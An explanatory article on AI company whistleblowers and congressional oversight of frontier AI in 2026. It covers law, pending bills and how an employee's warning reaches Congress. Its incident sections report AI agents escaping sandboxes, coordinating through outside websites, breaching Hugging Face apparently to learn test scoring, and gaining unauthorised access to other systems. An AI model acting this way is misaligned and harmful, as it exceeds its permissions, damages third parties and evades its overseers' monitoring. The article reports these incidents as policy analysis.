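# AI company whistleblowers and congressional oversight

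## What is congressional oversight, and who counts as a whistleblower?

Through congressional oversight, the US Congress gathers information to write laws and to supervise the federal agencies that carry them out. Oversight matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a few private firms hold most of the detailed knowledge about the most capable general-purpose models. Staff at these frontier AI companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see test results, security lapses and internal disagreements that officials may never see. Since 2024, some of those employees have taken their concerns to regulators, senators or the public. The press tends to call all of them whistleblowers, but the law protects only a smaller group, so someone who loses a job after speaking up may have no legal remedy.

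### What oversight is and whom it reaches

Most oversight concerns the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies and how they carry out policy. Congress can use the same methods on private companies.

The Constitution does not mention a congressional power of oversight. The Supreme Court has inferred it from the power to legislate, reasoning that a legislature cannot write sensible laws about conditions it does not understand. The leading case, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), arose when a Senate committee investigating the Justice Department sought testimony from the attorney general's brother, a private citizen. The justices upheld the demand, observing that when Congress lacks the information it needs, as it often does, "recourse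 must be had to others who do possess it".

Congress can therefore investigate a company or its employees on any subject on which it could pass a law. Members may not pry into private affairs that have no connection with legislation, and they may not put anyone on trial, since prosecution belongs to the executive branch and judgment to the courts. AI safety is clearly a permitted subject, and so is the trade in AI chips. On 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about his company's compliance with export controls, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

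An agency's power is different because it can order a company to do something and penalise a refusal where a statute gives it authority. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The department withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity to the government, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to impose it again.

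No congressional committee could have issued that order. A committee could have asked Anthropic for records, questioned its executives and published what it learned. It could also have asked Lutnick why he imposed the licence requirement and then dropped it. But to change how a company builds or releases a model, Congress has to pass a statute and either get the president's signature or override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

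In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrols", such as annual budget hearings, members inspect agencies on their own initiative. In "fire alarms", Congress relies on outsiders to notice trouble and report it. The Congressional Research Service cites the 2014 scandal over veterans' hospitals as an example of a fire alarm. Journalists and an inspector general reported that patients had died while waiting for care, and Congress then investigated and legislated. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about government agencies, but the distinction also applies to AI companies. Because no federal agency administers a safety statute for AI models, routine hearings with officials are likely to reveal less about what happens inside the firms, leaving Congress more dependent on people who report problems.

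### Four kinds of speaker

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it, such as a manager, company director, regulator or senator. People apply the word to at least four kinds of speaker, whose positions differ a good deal.

The most familiar kind of whistleblower is an employee who reports illegal conduct. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements with staff illegally discouraged them from going to regulators. Existing statutes suit this kind of whistleblower best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that whistleblower protections in many sectors and jurisdictions centre on violations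 of law.

Other employees warn of dangers that are legal. Because few statutes deal specifically with AI, much of what alarms experts is likely to be lawful. The signatories of the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", who included current and former staff of frontier AI companies, wanted to be free to give such warnings. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy. The release may be clearly risky and break the company's commitment without violating any statute. A law written for reports of crime or fraud might not cover an engineer who reports it. The California group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith warnings.

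Some employees resign and speak publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, did so in May 2024, writing that safety had taken second place to products. Such a statement may reveal no secrets and accuse nobody of an offence. It is valuable as the judgement of someone who worked inside the company and gave up a good job to share it. The company can no longer fire that person, but it may still be able to pressure them through contracts or unsold shares.

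The last kind of speaker shares information with an outside safety organisation. Some companies allow a third-party evaluator, such as the research group METR, to examine their models, records or safety practices, and employees may talk to its staff as part of the arrangement. The employer may object if it thinks someone has shared too much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that he had sent a document about safety precautions to three outside researchers for comment and that the company treated this as a leak. He sent it to individuals, but the same difficulty arises with organisations. People outside government may understand a technical warning better than any official, but they cannot order a remedy, and a law that protects reports to the authorities may not cover reports to outsiders.

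One person can fit several of these descriptions. An engineer might warn the board about a lawful risk, resign when nothing happens, and then give a regulator evidence of an offence. Each act can have a different legal status, even if the same concern motivated all three.

### Retaliation, protected disclosures and the two agreements

Retaliation is a penalty that someone suffers for making a disclosure. It includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and the loss of pay or shares.

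A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who makes it and who receives it. Suppose a tester at an AI company discovers that colleagues have falsified a safety result. The law may protect her if she reports a violation of law to the agency named in a statute, but it may not if she gives the same file to a journalist. If she works for a contractor rather than for the company itself, the statute may not cover her at all. Bommasani and colleagues treat the status of contractors as a central question for AI. Covering them would improve accountability, but companies might have to build extra reporting channels.

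Contracts can also restrict what workers say. A nondisclosure agreement forbids a worker to reveal the company's confidential information, and firms have ordinary reasons for wanting one, since details of how a leading model was trained would be valuable to a rival. A worker bound only by this kind of agreement may still leave and call the company reckless, as long as they reveal no confidential details. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a worker to criticise the company, even with information that is public or true, so repeating a criticism already published in a newspaper may breach it. The California group deliberately did not address how nondisclosure agreements interact with whistleblower law, though it called the matter essential to any policy.

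### Federal AI law in December 2026

No federal statute yet imposes safety duties specifically on developers of frontier models. Laws that apply to businesses in general, including those on fraud and export controls, also apply to AI companies. Tam's *United States*, a guide for developers and their business partners, describes other federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the mandatory proposals as not yet law.

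In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under one clause, that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a compulsory licence or permit. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Trump. It covers subjects including internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is also voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond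 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The binding rules written for frontier developers are state laws. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Tam also mentions Connecticut, where legislators took a narrower approach focused on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks.

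Congress has worked more on the hardware and energy that AI depends on than on the models. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that a law Trump signed on 3 December 2026 speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centres to plan for the cost of their electricity. Congressional leaders have also agreed that the annual defence bill will include three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland thinks this makes the three bills much more likely to pass, but they would regulate hardware sellers and not AI developers' safety practices.

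Of the bills that would reach those practices, the FRONTIER Act has attracted the most bipartisan support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Its main provisions would require developers to disclose details of their frontier models, plan for the gravest risks, report safety incidents to the government and let independent organisations check their work (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The longer draft from which the bill came included whistleblower protections for AI employees (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower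 Protection Act, deals only with those protections.

The sponsors disagree about what should happen to the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. Other members want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a law requiring companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which of these ideas could end up in a final law.

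Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, when the new members' terms begin. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A law on frontier AI will therefore need some Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature.

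The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) explains that only a committee can open an official inquiry and that the majority party supplies the committee chairs, so members of the minority have to depend on voluntary cooperation. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have already named AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for investigation in the new year. In most Senate committees, though, a chair needs the consent of the senior minority member to issue a subpoena.

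## Why would lawmakers need accounts from inside AI companies?

In August 2024 The Washington Post reported that policymakers said they could not "effectively create new AI policies without the help of whistleblowers". The story, which the Press Herald reprinted, did not name the policymakers. Its main example was Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, whose staff had asked OpenAI for its employment agreements and had not received them. The reasoning behind the claim has five steps:

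1. To regulate a risk well, lawmakers need to know what it is and how serious it is.
2. Frontier AI companies hold most of that knowledge.
3. The companies have reasons to keep some of it from lawmakers.
4. Congress's other sources of information leave gaps.
5. Insiders can therefore tell lawmakers things they could not learn in any other way.

The first four steps of the argument are fairly sound, with qualifications. The conclusion is too strong as worded, because Congress learned much of what it knows about recent failures from the companies themselves and from outside investigators.

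### What Congress needs to know, and who knows it

Lawmakers could make AI developers pay for any harm their models cause, or ban a class of system outright, without seeing any test results. But most proposals are more selective. If a law requires safeguards only above some level of capability, the people choosing that level need to know what current models can do and how well existing safeguards work. Otherwise they may burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones.

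Few people dispute that AI companies know more than Congress does. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that policymakers struggle to tell how fast AI research is accelerating because most of it happens inside the leading companies (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Still, outsiders sometimes find what a company has not reported. Reuters discovered that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*).

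Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Details of how a model was trained could help a rival, and details of a security flaw could help a criminal. But companies may also withhold information to reassure investors or avoid lawsuits, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a mild example. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A senator who read only the public version would have got a firmer answer than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk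 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why legislatures wait for alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz, who drew the distinction between police patrols and fire alarms, argued that members of Congress appeared to neglect oversight because they had good reason to prefer alarms. With patrols, members spend time on decisions that have harmed nobody, and because they can examine only a sample, they also miss much of what is going wrong. With alarms, other people do most of the work of watching, and members can still take credit for fixing problems. Congress's job is then to make it possible for people to complain, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to challenge a decision.

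A shortage of technical staff makes it even harder for Congress to look for problems itself. Congress has had no technology office of its own since it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the Government Accountability Office, its auditing arm, does some similar work. A single AI company may hold hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models at work. No committee could read them all, but an engineer who knows which ones matter could direct a congressional aide to them.

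The theory fits AI companies less well than agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind citizens and interest groups who feel the effects of an official decision and object. When a model misbehaves inside a company's test environment, people outside the company aren't affected unless the harm spreads. Until then, only people who work for the company can raise the alarm, and they may lose their jobs for doing so. Lawmakers who hear nothing therefore can't easily tell whether the tests are going well or the staff are afraid to speak.

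### What the other sources reveal and miss

Companies' own disclosures can be surprisingly frank. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were escaping their sandbox, an isolated testing space, and reaching the open internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports both admissions. Outsiders would have found it very hard to establish either fact.

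But a company can disclose only what it has found. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic described three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

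A company also chooses how to interpret what it discloses. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents of this kind were best explained by a misconfigured test, not by misaligned goals in the model. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it later walked the letter back.

Mandatory incident reporting, such as California's, takes away a company's choice about whether to disclose an incident, but only for events the law covers. The Next Web noted that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

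Third-party evaluators see much more, though they cannot always share it. For its study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, METR received scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The full report ran to about 100 pages, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

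METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

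METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what they are missing. Other METR reviews came with different terms:

- In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and saw five passages that the company had cut from the public version.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where METR said so.
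- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but cut nothing.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is weaker as a reason to withhold the evidence from Congress, because a committee could read the full report in private without giving it to rival developers. Each additional reader could still leak it, though. thezvi has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, a suggestion he credits to Kelsey Piper.

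Even the full report would have gaps, since Anthropic withheld a few items from METR as too sensitive and kept some subjects out of the interviews. Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. The researchers say this was partly because of their work with outside researchers, while the company says it was because of how they handled sensitive information. The dismissals may discourage others, as the three warn in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

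Government testers can observe a model directly. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute published worrying results from its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

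Such tests show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer ignored a warning about it. US officials also need the company's cooperation to review a model before release, because the review set up by the June executive order is voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system, according to Capitol Releases. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests.

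A subpoena can compel a company to produce emails and other internal records that none of these sources would normally include, but someone has to know what to ask for. A narrow demand may miss the document that matters, and a broad one may bury it among thousands of others. House Democrats, who were in the minority, had to rely on letters after the breach.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

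In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. More than 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to operate independently had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They appear to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026) and disclosed it on 21 July.

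OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. Agents first got past its internet controls on 26 May, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The company let the evaluations continue each time, according to a letter from Casar (2026), the Texas Democrat who has led the House inquiries.

Congress learned most of this without a whistleblower. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR released the findings of two of its own researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, who had spent six days at OpenAI. Their investigation had limits. They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not review how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation or establish when the company became aware of the agents' behaviour. Hawley complained that they had also been unable to query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

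Meanwhile, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company did not, by default, monitor the system on which it evaluated models, according to The Decoder. Some of what insiders told the press soon appeared in congressional questions. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) began his list of questions to OpenAI with an unnamed employee's remark to Time magazine about related incidents inside the company.

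Casar had acted earlier, leading 28 members of Congress on 10 August in demanding more information from OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). The company replied on 31 August, referring him to its published accounts and the outside investigation. Two days later Casar called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters it had left open, including how often models had reached the internet without authorisation and whether OpenAI had told law enforcement. None of the nine concerned warnings from employees, presumably because nobody in Congress had heard of any.

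The warnings became public on 29 September in a New York Times investigation, which DT Next reprinted in full as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the breach, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages between the employees and executives, but they relied on the employees' word for the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

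OpenAI denies neglecting such concerns. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took every security report seriously, had internal channels for safety issues and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. He conceded "a need to move faster" and said that OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened security in research and testing. In his published comments, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with executives. In its account of the incident, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning.

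On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to OpenAI again. They pointed out that its reply of 31 August had not mentioned the employees' warnings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The omission does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, because whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails or may have answered only what the members had asked. But Congress learned of the emails from a newspaper, a month after the reply.

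Nobody can be sure that heeding the two employees would have prevented the breach, but OpenAI has supplied some evidence in their favour. In late October it said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Catching an attack live is harder than flagging it with a monitor designed afterwards, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have made a difference.

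Even without the emails, Congress would have known that OpenAI had missed several alerts. The employees added evidence that executives had heard the underlying complaint months earlier and had prioritized the release schedule. That could change what a law should require. Congress might set a technical standard for monitoring if OpenAI failed to notice the danger. If managers knew their monitoring was weak and continued anyway, Congress might also want to give someone outside the product team the power to stop a test.

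A determined committee with a subpoena might eventually have found the emails without an insider. But insiders can tell lawmakers about such things sooner and tell them what to look for, though lawmakers still have to judge how far to believe them.

### Would mandatory reporting make whistleblowers unnecessary?

OpenAI itself wants Congress to pass national rules on incident reporting, testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. If such rules worked well, officials would regularly receive comparable information from every large developer without waiting for an employee to risk a career. Whistleblowers are a more erratic source because they rarely come forward and know only part of the story, and a company with loyal or frightened staff may never have one.

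Developers now largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents and what information reaches officials, as Branch (2026) complains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. A statute could take away much of that discretion, and good reporting rules would reduce lawmakers' need for insider accounts.

A rule that covered the two employees' emails would be harder to write. The emails described a weakness in testing and were sent when no breach of Hugging Face had occurred, so a duty to report breaches would not have covered them. Congress could go further and require companies to record internal safety objections and send them to a regulator. That would help, but managers would still decide which complaints counted as objections and how to summarise them.

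Reporting rules are also hard to enforce. If a company files no report, a regulator cannot easily tell whether the company had no incident, failed to detect one, or decided that the event fell below the reporting threshold. Inspectors with permanent access might find out if they looked in the right place, but an employee who was there may already know. Reports would also make employees' claims easier to check, because officials could compare them with what the company had filed.

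## How does an employee's concern reach Congress?

Congress has no central office that receives warnings from AI company employees. An employee who wants to warn lawmakers about a danger has to pick a member or committee, convince busy aides that the matter deserves their time, and hope that someone with enough power takes it up. Nobody in Congress has to act on a disclosure, and each step they do take makes it easier for the company to identify the employee.

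Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company discovers that nobody is monitoring the test runs of a new model. She has told her manager twice, and the tests have gone on as before. She wants Congress to know, but she also wants to keep her job.

### From legal advice to a confidential interview

An employee should begin with a lawyer who has handled whistleblower cases, because congressional staff cannot give her legal advice. The lawyer can tell her which laws might protect her, what her nondisclosure agreement covers and which documents she may lawfully keep, and has a duty to keep her name confidential. Forwarding files to a personal account before calling the lawyer may be her worst mistake at this stage, because the company could fire her for that and say the firing had nothing to do with her warning.

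A whistleblower support organisation can help an employee find a lawyer or approach Congress for her. The Signals Network, one such group, cautions in *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022) that many congressional offices are overwhelmed and lack an official process for disclosures, so they may not be the best place to go first. A support organisation can describe the problem without naming her, but then aides cannot question her directly, and more people know who she is. Her conversations with the organisation may also lack the legal privilege that covers those with a lawyer.

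Next she has to choose whom to contact. In *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a small advisory body in the House, advises sources to consider which committee has jurisdiction, which members care about the subject, who has a good record with whistleblowers, and who represents the source's own state or district. Her own representative has a reason to help a constituent but may not sit on a relevant committee. If she wants a committee to compel the company to produce records, she needs the majority's staff, who work for the chair.

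Several Senate committees share jurisdiction over AI, including Commerce and Intelligence. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, has pointed out that the subject also touches the committees for energy, financial markets and the workforce, among others, as Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face breach falls under a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act falls under the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The senators best placed to investigate an employee's warning may therefore have no control over the bill that would protect the employee for giving it.

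An employee may first contact Congress by phone, email or web form, and a junior caseworker may be the first to handle her message. The Ombuds recommends that she keep the first meeting to a short summary with a timeline, focus on the consequences for the public, and hand over no documents. She should also say whether she wants an investigation, help against retaliation or something else, and agree with staff on how they may use her information. If she writes from a work laptop, her employer may be able to read the message. A more common problem is that nobody answers. Staff of several committees told Congress's auditors that working well with whistleblowers takes direct experience (GAO 2020), and she may reach an aide who has none.

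An interested aide will then check her account. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Case Management Intake Workflow* (2021) has staff ask her for detailed summaries of the main evidence, look for witnesses who can corroborate it, and find out whether she has gone to anyone else. With her consent, they may also question third parties. Only people who need to know should have access to the file. If the matter does not fit the office's priorities, staff can refer her elsewhere and close it, even if the danger is serious.

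Checking an employee's concern with outsiders can expose her even if nobody gives her name. If only five people at the company know that the monitoring is off, an aide who calls an outside expert to ask about it may start a conversation that reaches the employee's manager within a day. The aide has to weigh that risk against the risk of embarrassing a member of Congress with a false story.

If her account holds up, staff will probably want a longer confidential interview with her lawyer present. A few aides, and perhaps the member, will then know her name. Committees can also hold formal interviews with a transcript. When House committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang behind closed doors at the start of December, four lawmakers were due to ask the questions, according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). A transcript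 prevents later disputes about what a witness said, but it could also be leaked.

Staff will eventually need evidence, and the safest way to get it is from the company. The Ombuds suggests that a source give Congress a "roadmap" of documents to request. The engineer could list the dates of the test runs, the name of the monitoring system and the title of the report that mentions the gap. The committee can then ask the company for those records, so she doesn't have to take them herself. But a request that is too exact will suggest that she is the source. Staff can make this less obvious by asking for more than they need, such as the monitoring records for every model the company tested that year.

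Two House rules offer some protection to an employee who takes a concern to Congress. As the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* explains, one forbids the House to retaliate against people for truthful disclosures to certain congressional offices. The other forbids it to publicly reveal the identity of someone who has engaged in protected whistleblowing with Congress, unless that person has agreed in writing or another exception applies. Neither rule binds senators or her employer.

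### The Ombuds and the Senate caucus

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds works for House offices and cannot take the engineer's disclosure. According to its *Congressional Services*, the office trains staff, supplies templates for handling cases and gives confidential advice on particular cases, including which committee should receive them. It covers whistleblowers from the public and private sectors, so an aide who hears from an AI company employee can call it for help.

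The Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus is an informal group of members, without power to issue subpoenas or hold official hearings. Grassley announced it in February 2015 with Ron Wyden, a Democrat, as his deputy (Wilmoth, 2015, *Bipartisan Group of Senators Launches Whistleblower Protection Caucus*). The two are now co-chairs (Government Executive, 2026). The caucus offers employees the attention of senators who know the law and have worked with whistleblowers before. Its leaders also write legislation and file court briefs. The Make It Safe Coalition, an alliance that supports whistleblowers, has thanked them for a brief they filed on behalf of corporate workers in the Supreme Court case *Murray v. UBS*.

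The caucus leaders also hear from the private sector. Grassley has said that AI whistleblowers have told him "that things aren't right", according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley (2025). But the whistleblowers whose careers he has helped rescue come mostly from government. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Celebrates Sunshine Week, Highlights Righteous Fight for Transparency* (2026) credits him with helping to restore the careers of at least 16 whistleblowers in a year, at agencies such as the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service. Senators vote on an agency's budget and confirm its leaders, so the agency has good reason to listen to them. They have no comparable power over an AI company that has fired an engineer.

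### Letters, hearings, subpoenas and contempt

The easiest way to act on her warning is to send the company a letter. Any member of Congress can do this, but the company can ignore the letter or answer selectively. When House members asked about the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI replied incompletely and a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On 9 September, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for records of how it had handled rogue AI activity, all due by 1 October (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI responded publicly that it had already investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

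Mother Jones called Hawley's inquiry closer to a mild concession to the industry's critics than a path to real regulation. That may prove right, but even a poor answer to a letter can be useful because it puts the company's account on the record. An insider can then see what is missing and tell staff what to ask next. Members often publish their letters, though, so her employer will also read the questions for clues.

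Members can also ask the company for a closed briefing. Executives may speak more freely there about security weaknesses, and the engineer's name need not come up. But outsiders cannot challenge what the executives tell Congress. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy helped prevent the legislation that should have followed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and it is hard to tell how much the format mattered. A private session is safer for an employee who still works at the company, and the committee can later publish findings that do not identify her.

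An employee who testifies at a public hearing gives up all anonymity, but senators from both parties can question her under oath, which can make her account more persuasive. People who have already left a company have less to lose by testifying. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, both testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) hearing.

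If the company refuses to cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records. Almost all House committees let the chair issue one alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. A subpoena can also help the source. If a committee orders the engineer to testify, she can tell her employer that she had no choice, and the company would have trouble enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against her for obeying. However, the company would learn from the order that Congress thinks she knows something.

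Enforcing a subpoena is slow. The House or Senate can vote to hold someone in contempt and ask for criminal charges, but federal prosecutors decide whether to bring them, and they work for the president. From January, a Democratic chamber would have to rely on Trump's Justice Department to prosecute an AI executive. Congress can instead ask a federal court to order the person to comply. Companies can contest the order and appeal, and House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends after two years, so a company with good lawyers can gain a lot by delaying. Most disputes end with the two sides negotiating which records the committee will see.

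The last possible result is a bill, in which staff might turn the engineer's warning into a requirement that developers monitor models during internal tests as well as after release. The staff would no longer need her name, though they might want her technical advice on the wording.

### Who the Speech or Debate Clause protects

Members of Congress can use an employee's information with little legal risk to themselves. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that they "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either chamber. The clause also protects other legislative acts (Congressional Research Service, *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause*), so a senator cannot be sued for describing the employee's evidence at a hearing. It does not protect conduct outside legislative work (Co-Equal, *Congressional Immunity*), which courts have held includes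 press releases.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause does not protect a person who supplies information to a member of Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, faced criminal charges until a judge dismissed the case over government misconduct.

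The Ombuds warns House staff that a private employer may accuse a source of stealing documents or bring an expensive defamation suit, and that even a meritless suit can badly disrupt someone's career. Staff may have to testify or produce records in the same case, so the office tells them to use House equipment and accounts, which lets the House's lawyers learn of any subpoena and contest it. It also tells them to get the source's consent before acting on what she has told them.

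### Trade secrets and classified material

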